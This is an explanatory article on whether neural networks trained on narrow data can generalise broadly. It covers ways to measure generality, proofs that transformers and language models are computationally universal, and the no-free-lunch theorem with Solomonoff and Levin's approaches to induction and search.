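# Whether neural networks trained on narrow data can achieve broad generality

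## What counts as narrow data and what counts as generality

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written instructions. Developers train the leading systems on enormous and varied collections of text, images and code, and much of what those systems can do seems to depend on that variety. To find out how much variety is necessary, some researchers train a network on narrow data, such as the output of one simple rule or a small part of a large family of problems, and test how far its abilities extend beyond that data. Their answers differ a good deal, partly because "narrow" and "general" can each mean several things.

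### Networks, tokens and training

A neural network consists of layers of small processing units, loosely inspired by neurons in the brain, and the connections between them. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and training changes these weights (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). The first layer receives the input as a list of numbers, each layer transforms the numbers it receives, and the last layer produces the output. Training usually starts from random weights. An algorithm runs the network on an example, computes how wrong the output was (the loss), adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and moves on to the next example.

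Most general-purpose systems today are transformers. A transformer's attention mechanism computes how much each position in the input should draw on the others, so that the processing of a pronoun can use the noun it stands for. Language transformers work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each identified by a number. In next-token prediction, the usual training task, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training raises the probability of the one that actually did. This procedure doesn't require words, so a token can also be a chess move or, with a small change to the input layer, a row of black and white cells.

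Pretraining is the long first phase, in which the network trains on most of its data. Fine-tuning is a shorter phase that follows, usually on data for a particular task. In reinforcement learning, the network makes its own attempts rather than imitating example answers. A scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. All three methods change the network's weights, unlike in-context learning, in which the network picks up a task from examples in its input. For example, if a user types three French words with their English translations and then a fourth French word alone, the network will usually translate the fourth.

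### Inside and outside the training distribution

Suppose someone trains a network to add. A generator draws two three-digit numbers at random, every pair being equally likely, and supplies the pair with its sum. That generator, with its probabilities, is the training distribution. It can produce 810,000 different pairs, and training might use 50,000 of them. If 417 + 268 happens not to be among the 50,000, the sum is new to the network, but the generator could easily have produced it, and a correct answer is generalisation of the ordinary kind. The generator never produces a sum of two ten-digit numbers. A correct answer there is out-of-distribution generalisation: good performance on cases that the training distribution never or almost never yields. ("Almost never" belongs in the definition because a generator that picks a number above 900 once in ten million draws leaves such numbers outside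 for all practical purposes.)

Two networks can score the same on three-digit sums but differently on ten-digit ones, if one carries out the schoolbook procedure and the other uses a patchwork that happens to fit the short cases. If Anyone Builds It's *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a web supplement to a book on the dangers of AI, illustrates the difference with two people. Alice, new in town, memorises the route to each shop she needs, while Beth studies the map. Alice may even be quicker on the routes she has memorised, but Beth is better able to find her way somewhere new.

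### Four ways for data to be narrow

Data can be narrow in the sense that very few rules generate them. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, trained each of their networks on a single elementary cellular automaton. This is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends only on its present value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, so eight bits specify the whole rule, and there are 256 such rules. The data are narrow only in that one short rule generates them. Random starting rows provide an endless supply of new data, and some of the rules produce intricate patterns that are hard to predict many steps ahead.

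Data can also be narrow because it covers only one subject, such as Java code or chess games, but no eight-bit rule generates such data. People write code for their own purposes, and a program that computes wages or sorts addresses contains some information about wages or addresses. Data on one subject can therefore be much broader than its label suggests, which matters whenever someone claims that a network learned about the world from data that excluded it.

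Data can also be narrow because it is limited to one medium, such as text without images or sound, or images without text. Web text covers nearly every subject, but it contains only words for colours, not the colours themselves.

The last kind of narrowness is the easiest to measure. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) used tasks that are linear functions of ten numbers. Each task multiplies the input numbers *x* by ten coefficients *w* and adds up the results, *y* = *w* · *x*, so the coefficients identify the task. Every *w* has length one, so the tasks lie on the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions, and the angle between two tasks measures how different they are. The training tasks all came from a cap around one pole. The researchers widened the cap in steps from 15° to 180°, which covers the whole sphere, and tested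 the networks on tasks in bands at every distance from the pole. Even the smallest cap contains infinitely many tasks, so they treated the number of training tasks and their spread as separate quantities. The inputs *x* come from the same source in training and testing, and only the relation between *x* and *y* is new. This therefore tests out-of-distribution generalisation to new tasks, whereas the addition example involved new cases of a single task.

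A finding about one of these restrictions is weak evidence about another. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of work on language systems, found that researchers mostly tested the recombination of known parts on fully artificial data and transfer across tasks and languages on natural data. It found very few studies that checked whether results on one kind of data predict results on the other.

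### Three ways to measure breadth

The hardest test of a network trained on narrow data is to give it a new kind of problem and score its answer, without examples or further training. This immediate performance is what most people imagine when they hear that a network has become general.

A more lenient test puts worked examples of the new task into the input and leaves the weights fixed. Goddard and colleagues tested their networks this way, with up to 50 examples at a time. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) distinguishes between learning a new task from the examples and recovering one seen in training, either of which could explain success on this test. In the sphere experiment, the weaker result would be a network that treats examples of a task outside the cap as if they came from the nearest task inside it. Such a network would appear competent just beyond the cap's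 edge but fail badly at the far pole.

The third test is whether a network trained further on data from the new task learns faster, or performs better with the same amount of that data, than one that started from random weights. Many claims of broad results from narrow data concern only this test.

Zhang and colleagues took networks pretrained on one automaton rule, froze the inner layers, and trained new input and output layers on sequence puzzles and on chess games. Nearly all the networks eventually solved the puzzles, so the researchers compared their speed instead of their accuracy. They calculated speed as one divided by the number of passes of training a network needed to reach 80% accuracy. For chess, they reported the final accuracy. The networks could not process chess moves until the new layers had been trained on chess games. The paper's summary ends with the conjecture that "creating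 intelligence may require only exposure to complexity", which goes far beyond what the experiments measured.

The same caution applies to stronger results. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained networks briefly on data from simple algorithms, such as sorting a list or removing duplicates, before training them on the standard data. This is a form of abstract pretraining that the researchers call procedural. The networks then reached the same loss as ordinary ones with 55% of the data for English text, 67% for computer code and 86% for school-style mathematics. But they had no command of English when the second phase began. The symbols in a sorting exercise don't correspond to English words, so between the phases the researchers reset the part of the network that represents individual tokens to random values.

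Jiang and colleagues also trained two networks on the same number of tokens of a task that requires retrieving one item from a long list. The network that started from random weights reached 10% accuracy, while the one first pretrained on balanced brackets reached 98%. Because both networks trained on retrieval, these figures don't show that bracket pretraining alone taught it.

Measuring learning speed can reveal differences that the other tests miss. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) used about 1% of small language models' pretraining tokens to train them to track items pushed onto and popped off a stack. After ordinary language pretraining, these models predicted text about as well as models without the stack phase. But after both were fine-tuned on 20,000 questions that require several facts in sequence, the stack-trained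 models scored up to 3.9 points higher on a 100-point scale. They improved on questions in which each step needs the answer to the one before, but showed no consistent benefit on questions that compare or merge separate facts. Faster learning of one thing therefore doesn't guarantee faster learning in general, so a claim of breadth based on learning speed needs evidence from a range of new tasks, as it does with the other measures.

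### Chollet's scale

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the software engineer and AI researcher François Chollet argued that learning speed is the right thing to measure. He considered skill at a task a poor measure of a system's intelligence, because a developer can produce that skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns limited knowledge and experience into new skill.

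Chollet also arranged kinds of generalisation on a scale. A program that plays noughts and crosses by searching every possible game does not generalise at all, because no position is new to it. Local generalisation means handling new cases from a known distribution on a known task, as an image classifier does with new photographs of cats and dogs. The unused three-digit sums in the addition example require only local generalisation. Broad generalisation means handling a wide category of related tasks, including situations that the system's makers did not foresee. Chollet's examples include a robot that can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything encountered before, and in 2019 Chollet's only examples of it were living creatures.

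His formal definition sets a range of tasks and asks, for each one, how much generalisation it demanded relative to the prior knowledge and the experience that the system used. Roughly, it averages over tasks the ratio

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Chollet expresses these quantities in terms of program length, the number of bits in the shortest program that produces a given thing. Experience in the denominator includes pretraining. By this definition, the networks of Jiang and colleagues did become more efficient, because a small amount of abstract data replaced a much larger amount of text. But those gains were on particular tasks, and the definition measures breadth only over whatever range of tasks someone has chosen. No procedure can compute program length in general, either, so the formula can guide the design of tests, such as Chollet's own ARC-AGI puzzles, but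 it can't be used to measure a system directly. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs those tests, defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as matching the learning efficiency of humans. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people ordinarily mean by the word.

### No agreed measure of generality

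Researchers disagree about how to measure generality. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores systems on ten cognitive domains taken from a theory of human abilities, and gave OpenAI's GPT-4 27% and its successor GPT-5 57%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the domain scores, because a system that scores 50% in each of two domains has the same mean as one that scores 100% in one and zero in the other, and few people would call them equally general. The paper proposes a family of averages that penalise such imbalance more and more heavily. Morris and colleagues (2023), at Google DeepMind, sorted systems into narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) thought two levels were too crude and proposed five. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's older definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, suits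 systems that act, but *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) points out that a program that only generates pictures often has no clear environment.

A better set of tests would not remove the problem underlying these disagreements. A score for breadth is an average over tasks, so it depends on how the tasks are weighted. As *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues in its case against "human-level" as a standard, no canonical distribution of tasks exists to supply those weights. *If Anyone Builds It*, whose argument depends heavily on the idea of general intelligence, concedes that there is no mature formal theory of it and that generality comes in degrees. Some researchers doubt that general intelligence exists at all. Experiments on narrow data can still produce meaningful results if researchers specify the restriction on the training data, the tasks outside it, and which of the three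 measures they used.

### Three claims to keep apart

The claim that a network trained on narrow data can become general can mean that a network can compute the general solution, that training on the narrow data finds that solution, or that training finds it with a practical amount of resources. These three claims differ greatly in the case of addition.

A function is expressible if some setting of the network's weights computes it. One can prove that ten-digit addition is expressible by constructing the weights, without any training data. This doesn't show that it is learnable from three-digit sums. Many settings of the weights fit every three-digit sum but fail on longer ones, and the training data give no reason to prefer a setting that works on both. The outcome depends on the learner's prior, meaning what it favours before it has any data. Neither a proof of expressibility nor a perfect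 score on the training distribution shows whether the network will add longer numbers correctly.

A solution can meet both other criteria and still require too many examples, too much computation or too large a network. These requirements can grow very fast as the range of tasks widens. A table of the sums of every pair of three-digit numbers has 810,000 entries and would fit on any phone. The same table for ten-digit numbers would be just as correct, but it would have about 80 billion billion entries.

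## In what sense a neural network can compute anything

The schoolbook method of addition, unlike a table of sums, works on numbers of any length, because it consists of a few rules for adding two digits and carrying. Asking what a system can compute usually means asking which methods like this it can carry out. Mathematicians have had a standard model of such methods since the 1930s.

### Turing machines

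In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that works on an endless tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol. The machine has a finite number of internal states and a head that stands over one cell at a time. At each step the head reads the symbol in its cell. A fixed table then gives, for that symbol and the current state, the symbol to write in its place, the direction to move one cell, and the next state. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods published a machine in 2009 with 15 states, labelled A to O, and two symbols, 0 and 1, so its table has 30 entries. In state J, for example, the machine halts if it reads a 1, but if it reads a 0, it writes a 1, moves left and enters state K.

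The Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can carry out any procedure that a person or device could follow mechanically. Nobody can prove the thesis, because "mechanical procedure" is an informal idea, but a Turing machine can simulate every known model of computation.

Turing also showed that one machine can simulate any other. This universal machine reads a coded description of another machine and its input from the tape, then reproduces what that machine would have done. The 30-entry machine of Neary and Woods is universal, and so is an ordinary computer, apart from its limited memory. A system that can simulate a universal machine is called Turing complete, which is what people usually mean when they say a network can "compute anything". "Anything" here covers only what some procedure can compute. Turing proved, for example, that no machine can correctly determine for every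 program whether that program will eventually stop.

A universal machine has no skills of its own. It adds if someone puts a program for addition on the tape.

### Rule 110

Universality also takes very little. Rule 110 is one of the 256 elementary cellular automata, and its whole rule fits on a line: a cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, unless the cell and both its neighbours are all 1, and otherwise it becomes 0. From a single 1, with nothing but 0s on either side, the first six rows are:

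```
0 0 0 0 0 1
0 0 0 0 1 1
0 0 0 1 1 1
0 0 1 1 0 1
0 1 1 1 1 1
1 1 0 0 0 1
```

Matthew Cook published a proof in 2004 that this rule is universal. On a suitable repeating background, some patterns travel along the row and change one another when they collide. Cook arranged the collisions to carry out the steps of a string-rewriting system that can simulate any Turing machine.

In Cook's proof, the program is encoded in the starting row. The rule is eight bits long and contains no method for sorting a list or playing chess. A network trained to predict the next row, as Zhang and colleagues trained theirs, could do so perfectly using an eight-entry table, so its success would not be evidence that it could run a program.

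### One pass through a transformer

A transformer that answers without writing anything down first is much weaker than a universal machine. It has a fixed number of layers, and every input, short or long, goes through each layer once. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) compares transformers with circuits to determine how much this rules out.

A circuit is a set of logic gates wired together without loops. A threshold gate takes any number of bits and outputs whether at least (or at most) *k* of them are 1. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, and its size is the number of gates. Each circuit takes a fixed number of bits, so a problem with inputs of every length needs a family of circuits, one for each length *n*. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by a family of threshold-gate circuits whose depth stays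 constant as *n* grows and whose size grows no faster than some power of *n*. Merrill and Sabharwal also required the family to be uniform, which means that one Turing machine, using memory proportional to log *n*, can print the circuit for any *n*. Without this requirement, the circuits for different lengths could be unrelated, and such families can solve some problems for which no algorithm exists.

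A transformer provably lies in uniform TC⁰ if its internal numbers have on the order of log *n* bits, just enough to identify any position in an input of length *n*. Threshold circuits of fixed depth can do the arithmetic of one layer at all positions simultaneously, and stacking a fixed number of them gives another circuit of fixed depth. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) tightened the bound by using a stricter kind of uniformity, in which the machine that describes the circuits has only logarithmic time.

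Finding the final order of five different cups in a row after a long list of swaps is probably outside TC⁰. A machine with 120 states, one for each order of the cups, can do this easily by reading the list from left to right. But the problem is as hard as any in NC¹, a class whose circuits may grow deeper in proportion to log *n*. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, as complexity theorists generally expect, no fixed transformer can solve the problem in a single pass for lists of every length. Under similar assumptions, a single pass also can't decide whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets, or solve systems of linear equations.

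Those assumptions are unproven. The best-known limit that doesn't depend on them concerns the permanent, a quantity computed from a square table of numbers. To compute it, you choose entries so that each row and column contains exactly one, multiply them, and add up the products over every such choice. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that no circuit family of the stricter uniform kind can compute the permanent at constant depth and polynomial size, so with the tightened bound a single pass can't compute it.

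The limits also apply only to sufficiently long inputs. A large network could handle every list of ten swaps, if necessary by memorising the answers. Within these limits, a single pass can work somewhat like a universal machine. Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer with fixed weights that can evaluate any TC⁰ circuit described in its input.

### Writing out intermediate steps

The cup puzzle becomes easy if the transformer can write down the order of the cups after each swap and read it back before the next one. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) calculates how the range of problems a transformer can solve grows with the number of intermediate tokens.

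| Intermediate tokens for an input of length *n* | What transformers can solve | What the classes mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Constant-depth threshold circuits |
| Proportional to log *n* | Only problems in L | A Turing machine with memory proportional to log *n* |
| Proportional to *n* | All regular languages, and nothing beyond the context-sensitive languages | Regular: a machine with finitely many states and no tape suffices. Context-sensitive: memory proportional to *n* suffices |
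| Any power of *n* | Exactly P | A Turing machine whose number of steps is at most some power of *n* |

A logarithmic number of tokens helps little. The network probably still can't solve the route-finding problem, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem that such a short chain would help with. With a linear number of tokens, the network can solve the cup puzzle, because the puzzle's correct answers form a regular language.

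The lower bounds in the table come from a construction in which each intermediate token records one step of a Turing machine, so *t* steps take *t* tokens. The transformer keeps no copy of the tape. To find out what is in the current cell, it must look back through its own output for the last time the head stood there. This is awkward, because attention computes averages. At step *i* the head's position *q* is available only as *q*/*i*, and at an earlier step *j* the position *k* is available as *k*/*j*, so equal positions have different values. Merrill and Sabharwal get round this with the normalisation that transformers apply anyway. They form the list (*q*/*i*, 1/*i*, −*q*/*i*, −1/*i*) and scale it to length one. The scaling cancels *i* and leaves

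(*q*, 1, −*q*, −1) / √(2*q*² + 2),

which depends on *q* alone. The inner product of two such lists is 1 exactly when the positions are equal, so attention can pick out the matching steps.

The construction is not limited to a power of *n* steps. It can follow any computation to the end, given as many tokens as the Turing machine needs and numbers whose precision grows slowly with the length of the text. But Merrill and Sabharwal chose the weights by hand and assumed an idealised form of attention that attends equally to some positions and ignores the rest.

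Trained transformers use softmax attention, which gives every visible position some weight. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proved that softmax attention with a chain of thought is enough for universality, provided the network represents the distances between tokens. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives explicit sizes for a softmax construction with low-precision numbers. By its formula, a hidden layer of 578 units is wide enough to simulate the 15-state universal machine with 32-bit addresses for the tape cells. Commercial language models have layers many times wider, so their size is not an obstacle.

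### A language model as a Lag system

A construction of this kind shows that suitable weights exist, but not that any network in use has them. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) set out to prove universality for an existing product, Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001, without changing its weights.

A language model produces text by repeatedly adding a token to the end of its input and reading the extended input. It can read only a limited number of tokens at a time, called its context window. For longer inputs, Schuurmans and colleagues changed this procedure so that the window starts at the beginning of the text, the model's output goes at the end of the text, and the window then moves forward by one symbol.

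With randomness switched off, this procedure is a Lag system, a model of computation that the logician Hao Wang introduced in 1963. A Lag system consists of a string of symbols and a list of rules. At each step it finds the rule that matches the first few symbols, appends that rule's output to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol. A deterministic language model always gives the same output for the same window contents, so anyone could in principle write it out as a very long list of such rules.

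The simplest Lag system moves the first symbol of a string to the end. It turns *abcd* into *bcda*, then *cdab*, then *dabc*, and then *abcd* again, so every symbol eventually reaches the front, where the system reads it.

To imitate a Turing machine, the system must also track and move the head. An asterisk can mark the head's position, with rules that look at the first two symbols. If neither has an asterisk, the system copies the first symbol to the end unchanged. If the second has one, the system adds an asterisk to the copy of the first. If the first has one, the system leaves it off the copy.

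```
a  b  c* d
b  c* d  a
c* d  a  b*
d  a  b* c
a  b* c  d
```

After four steps the letters are back in order and the asterisk has moved one place to the left.

Moving the head to the right is much harder. A symbol's new copy can depend only on that symbol and its right-hand neighbour, so information flows leftwards and has to travel nearly all the way round the ring. One mark stays at the starting place, a fast mark circles the string, and a slow mark moves one place left for each circuit of the fast one. When the slow mark arrives just to the right of the starting place, it is at the head's new position. In the full simulation, with a string of *n* symbols, one leftward step of the Turing machine takes 2*n* steps of the Lag system, and a rightward step within the existing tape takes *n*(*n* − 1)² + 3*n*. For a string of 100 symbols, a move to the left takes 200 steps and a move to the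 right takes 980,400.

The last requirement is that the string must be able to grow. A system that deletes one symbol and appends one symbol at every step has a string of constant length, and Schuurmans and colleagues proved that no such system is universal. They therefore let the model append two symbols when the simulated head reaches the marker at the end of the tape. These are a blank cell and a new end marker, which replace the old marker.

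Schuurmans and colleagues applied this translation to the 15-state machine of Neary and Woods. Each symbol in the resulting Lag system combines a tape symbol, a state (or a blank) and a control mark (or a blank). The system has 262 symbols and 2,027 rules, of which 16 append two symbols. The researchers gave every symbol a two-token code and wrote a prompt listing all the rules. To check each rule, they added its pair of symbols to the prompt and compared the model's output with the correct one. After some experimenting, they found a single prompt that led the model to apply all 2,027 rules correctly.

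This finite check covers computations of any length. The model's input at each step is only the prompt and two symbols, and it has no memory of earlier steps. So if it applies every rule correctly once, and always gives the same output for the same input, it will apply the rules correctly at every step.

### What the proof requires

The computation needs unlimited memory, which is outside the network. The string may grow to any length, but the model reads only two symbols of it at a time. Another program has to store the string, move the window and append the output. Schuurmans and colleagues reply that this program makes no decisions, unlike the software in Schuurmans's earlier proof, which parsed the model's output and managed a separate memory. That is an improvement, but nobody using a chatbot runs it this way. In training, gemini-1.5-pro-001 learned to predict the token directly after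 the window, whereas here its output goes at the end of a string that it mostly can't see.

Every step must also be correct. If the model made random errors at a rate of one in a million, it would have about a 38% chance of completing the 980,400 steps of a single rightward move on 100 symbols without an error. The researchers set the model to choose its most probable output every time and fixed all sources of randomness, which rules out such errors. The proof still relies on the model's operator running the same software in the same way indefinitely. Google has since withdrawn the Gemini models, and Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) acknowledge in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* that outsiders can no longer verify the result for Gemini. They repeated the demonstration with Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, whose weights anyone can download, using a smaller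 system of 1,857 rules over 249 symbols.

The program also comes from outside the model. The prompt contains the rules of the universal machine, and the starting string contains the program for it to run. The model only finds the right line in a table and copies out the answer. A much simpler device could do that. Schuurmans and colleagues also show that, with the same decoding procedure, a 4-gram model can simulate any Turing machine. A 4-gram model is a table that gives the next symbol after each combination of three, and it involves no neural network.

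A computer's processor is also a simple component that needs separate memory and someone else's program, and no one denies that computers are universal. So the proof seems sound as a proof about computation. But it implies little about generality, since a new processor that can run any program still can't play chess until someone gives it a chess program.

### Networks with no training at all

Schuurmans and colleagues ended their 2024 paper with what they called an extreme conjecture, that a language model with random weights is almost certainly a universal computer already, and that training on text only makes its input and output understandable to people. Lewandowski and colleagues tested this on small networks of three designs, including one based on attention. They kept each network's random weights fixed and trained only an encoder, which turns each of the 249 symbols into a list of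 numbers, and a decoder, which turns lists of numbers back into symbols. They wanted to find codes with which the random network would map every pair of symbols to the right output. With codes of 64 numbers each, every run succeeded, from 30 random starts for each design.

The untrained network does combine the two symbols, but training selected the symbols' codes so that the network's arbitrary output would match the correct answer. With 64 numbers for each of 249 symbols, the codes alone provide about 16,000 adjustable values for satisfying 1,857 rules. Every training update used the complete list of rules, leaving no unseen cases on which the networks could generalise, broadly or narrowly.

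Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training improves a model's "programmability", the ease of finding a prompt that produces the desired behaviour, without changing its computational power. They also argue that when a language model fails at reasoning or planning, the fault can in principle lie with the prompt, because a suitable prompt exists for anything computable. By the same argument, a laptop's failure at any computable task can be blamed on the lack of the right program, which is true but doesn't help a person who doesn't have that program. The more useful conclusion for the question of narrow data is that universality can't explain why a trained network does well on new tasks and an untrained one does not, if networks with random weights are also universal under this procedure.

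### One network and inputs of every length

Theorists still disagree about whether a single transformer counts as universal without an arrangement like the sliding window. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) object that many existing proofs construct a different transformer for each maximum input length. They prove that one fixed transformer with numbers of fixed precision is not Turing complete, even with a chain of thought. Part of the reason is that common transformers represent a token's position by angles, and with rounding the angles eventually repeat. For example, the sums 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 and so on all have different answers, but a network that rounds its numbers can't give a different answer to every one of them.

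More precision doesn't entirely solve the problem. In a transformer with *L* layers reading *n* tokens, Qiao and colleagues showed, changing one token other than the last alters the final output scores by at most

*C* (ln *n*)^(*L*−1) / *n*,

where *C* depends only on the network. This shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Changing one digit of a long sum changes the correct answer, yet the scores from which the network picks its next token hardly move. The correct token's lead over its nearest rival therefore falls below any margin fixed in advance.

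*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that a transformer of fixed size and precision can simulate any Turing machine if its context window is long enough. It also proves that a window of length *s*(*n*) suffices for exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to *s*(*n*). This doesn't contradict the negative result of Qiao and colleagues, because the theorems are about different idealised networks and the outcome depends on details such as the treatment of positions and the length of the window. Qiao and colleagues also prove that fixed-precision transformers regain universality when placed in a loop with a separate memory and simple tools, an arrangement usually called an agent. For any Turing machine, some agent of this kind reproduces it. Their negative result doesn't apply to the Gemini demonstration for much the same reason,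 since the long string is in outside storage and the transformer never has to read it all at once.

### From expressible to learnable

Hardly any of this work concerns training on examples of a task and testing on something else. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues come closest. They prove universality using only transformers of a type that can generalise to longer inputs, so every computable task has the kind of solution that training on short inputs might find and that would also work on longer ones. They then trained transformers on several tasks that require non-linear arithmetic, and they regard the results as support for the theory. But they tested the transformers on the same tasks they had trained them on, and generalising to longer inputs is a smaller step than generalising to a new task.

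The power to express every procedure has a drawback for a learner with narrow data. A universal system can express endless wrong procedures that fit three-digit sums as well as the schoolbook method does. A weaker system can express fewer of them, which might make the right procedure easier to find. Merrill and Sabharwal raised the possibility that the limits they had proved for a single pass might help a transformer learn by narrowing the range of functions it can represent, but they said they had no evidence for this.

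## What it would cost to learn every kind of task

A learner that can represent every function and favours none of them learns nothing about cases it hasn't seen. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorem for learning, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s. According to the theorem, no learning method, even one that strongly favours some functions, does better than guessing on unseen cases, on average over all possible tasks weighted equally.

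### Five labels seen and three to guess

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the theorem with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl, and the task is to predict from these features whether it is tasty. In bits, suppose a learner has seen five of the eight labels:

```
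000 → 0    001 → 0    010 → 0    011 → 1    100 → 0
```

One rule that fits is the majority rule, which answers 1 if at least two of the three bits are 1. Another answers 1 if the last two bits are both 1. The two rules disagree about 101 and 110, which the learner hasn't seen, and agree about 111, which it hasn't seen either. These three inputs can have eight combinations of labels:

| True labels of 101, 110, 111 | Majority rule: number right | Last-two-bits rule: number right |
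|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Total out of 24 | 12 | 12 |

Every other method also gets 12, because any answer it gives for 101, 110 or 111 is right in four rows and wrong in the other four. A method that finds a good rule and then answers the opposite does equally well. More data wouldn't help, since after seven labels the eighth could still be either 0 or 1.

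*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows that learning from experience which kinds of rule tend to work doesn't solve the problem. The same counting argument applies if each past task counts as one example and the next task is the unseen case. The paper illustrates this with an imaginary population in which evolution can't produce a useful prior because the population starts without one. Each creature is born with a fixed function from 19 numbers to 19 numbers. Each day, they are tested on one new number, and only those with the right answer survive. If all functions are equally common at the start, the survivors of three days are right about those three numbers, but only one in 19 of them survives the fourth day, the same fraction as on the first.

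### The world is not a uniform draw

The standard reply is that learners don't face all possible tasks with equal probability. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the uniform average is unmotivated and amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. In the table, each row has a probability of one in eight whatever the first five labels were, so those labels contain no information about the other three. Wolpert later wrote, in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), that performance depends on how well the learner is aligned with the tasks that actually occur. The theorem therefore shows that any advantage on unseen cases has to come from a prior that suits the world, not that all learners are equally good in practice.

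In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tested how much real tasks differ from tasks drawn uniformly at random. A program that outputs a string of random labels is almost never much shorter than the string itself, because there are too few short programs to cover most strings. The share of strings that can be shortened by *k* bits is at most 2^(1−*k*), so fewer than one in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets of tables and photographs, and on most of them saved far more bits than chance could explain. Real tasks, or at least the ones people collect data on, tend to have short descriptions.

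### Solomonoff's prior

Ray Solomonoff had proposed a prior for such a world in 1964. It gives every program *p* for a universal machine the weight 2^(−|*p*|), where |*p*| is the program's length in bits, so each additional bit halves the weight. The probability of a sequence *x* is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with *x*:

*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−|*p*|).

The method discards programs that contradict the data and leaves the weights of the others unchanged. To predict the next bit, it compares the total weight of the remaining programs that output 1 next with the total weight of those that output 0.

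This gives a remarkably strong guarantee, and the proof is short. Suppose a program of *K* bits generates the data. That program alone contributes 2^(−*K*) to the sum, so *M*(*x*) never falls below 2^(−*K*), however long the data become. But *M*(*x*) is also at most the product of the probabilities that the method gave to each bit before seeing it. Taking logarithms,

Σ −log₂(probability given to the bit that came) ≤ *K*.

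A wrong guess means that the actual bit had a probability of one half or less, which adds at least 1 to the left side. If the source has a 40-bit program, the method therefore makes at most 40 wrong guesses, even over a billion bits. Solomonoff later proved a similar result for sources that involve chance, where the program length of the true distribution limits the total squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* starts from this result. These results don't contradict Wolpert, because the guarantee is useless for a million random bits, which usually have no program much shorter than a million bits.

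The guarantee limits the number of mistakes but not when they happen, which matters a lot for narrow data. Suppose the data are three-digit sums for a long time and then ten-digit sums. A short program that is right about three-digit sums and wrong about longer ones may still have most of the weight at the switch, which can cause a burst of errors. The method recovers because it keeps learning from the new sums. A network whose training ended with the three-digit sums can do this only through whatever in-context learning it has.

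The method also can't be carried out. To add up the weights, one would have to know which programs will eventually produce the data, and Turing's result about stopping programs rules that out. No predictor that a computer can run has the same guarantee, as Sterkenburg (2026) shows in *Solomonoff induction* with an argument that goes back to Hilary Putnam. For any such predictor, one can build a sequence by computing its probabilities for the next bit at each step and choosing a bit to which it gives one half or less. The sequence is computable, because this recipe is a program, yet the predictor never learns it. Computers can approximate Solomonoff's predictions ever more closely, but no one can ever tell how close the approximation is.

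The other difficulty is the choice of universal machine. A program that is short in one language can be long in another. Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be huge. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a bad enough machine makes the error bound arbitrarily large. Sterkenburg also doubts that the method works because it favors short programs. The proof needs only that every program has some weight *w*, and the total loss is then at most −log₂ *w*. Someone who gave a large weight to a particular long program would learn its output quickly and some other outputs more slowly.

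### Levin's universal search

In 1973, Leonid Levin found a method that does run on a computer and solves problems whose solutions can be checked, such as factoring a large number. The non-technical guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* introduces the idea with two candidate programs when nobody knows which is faster. Running them alternately takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. Levin extended this to all programs by giving each program *p* a share of the computing time equal to 2^(−|*p*|), where |*p*| is its length in bits.

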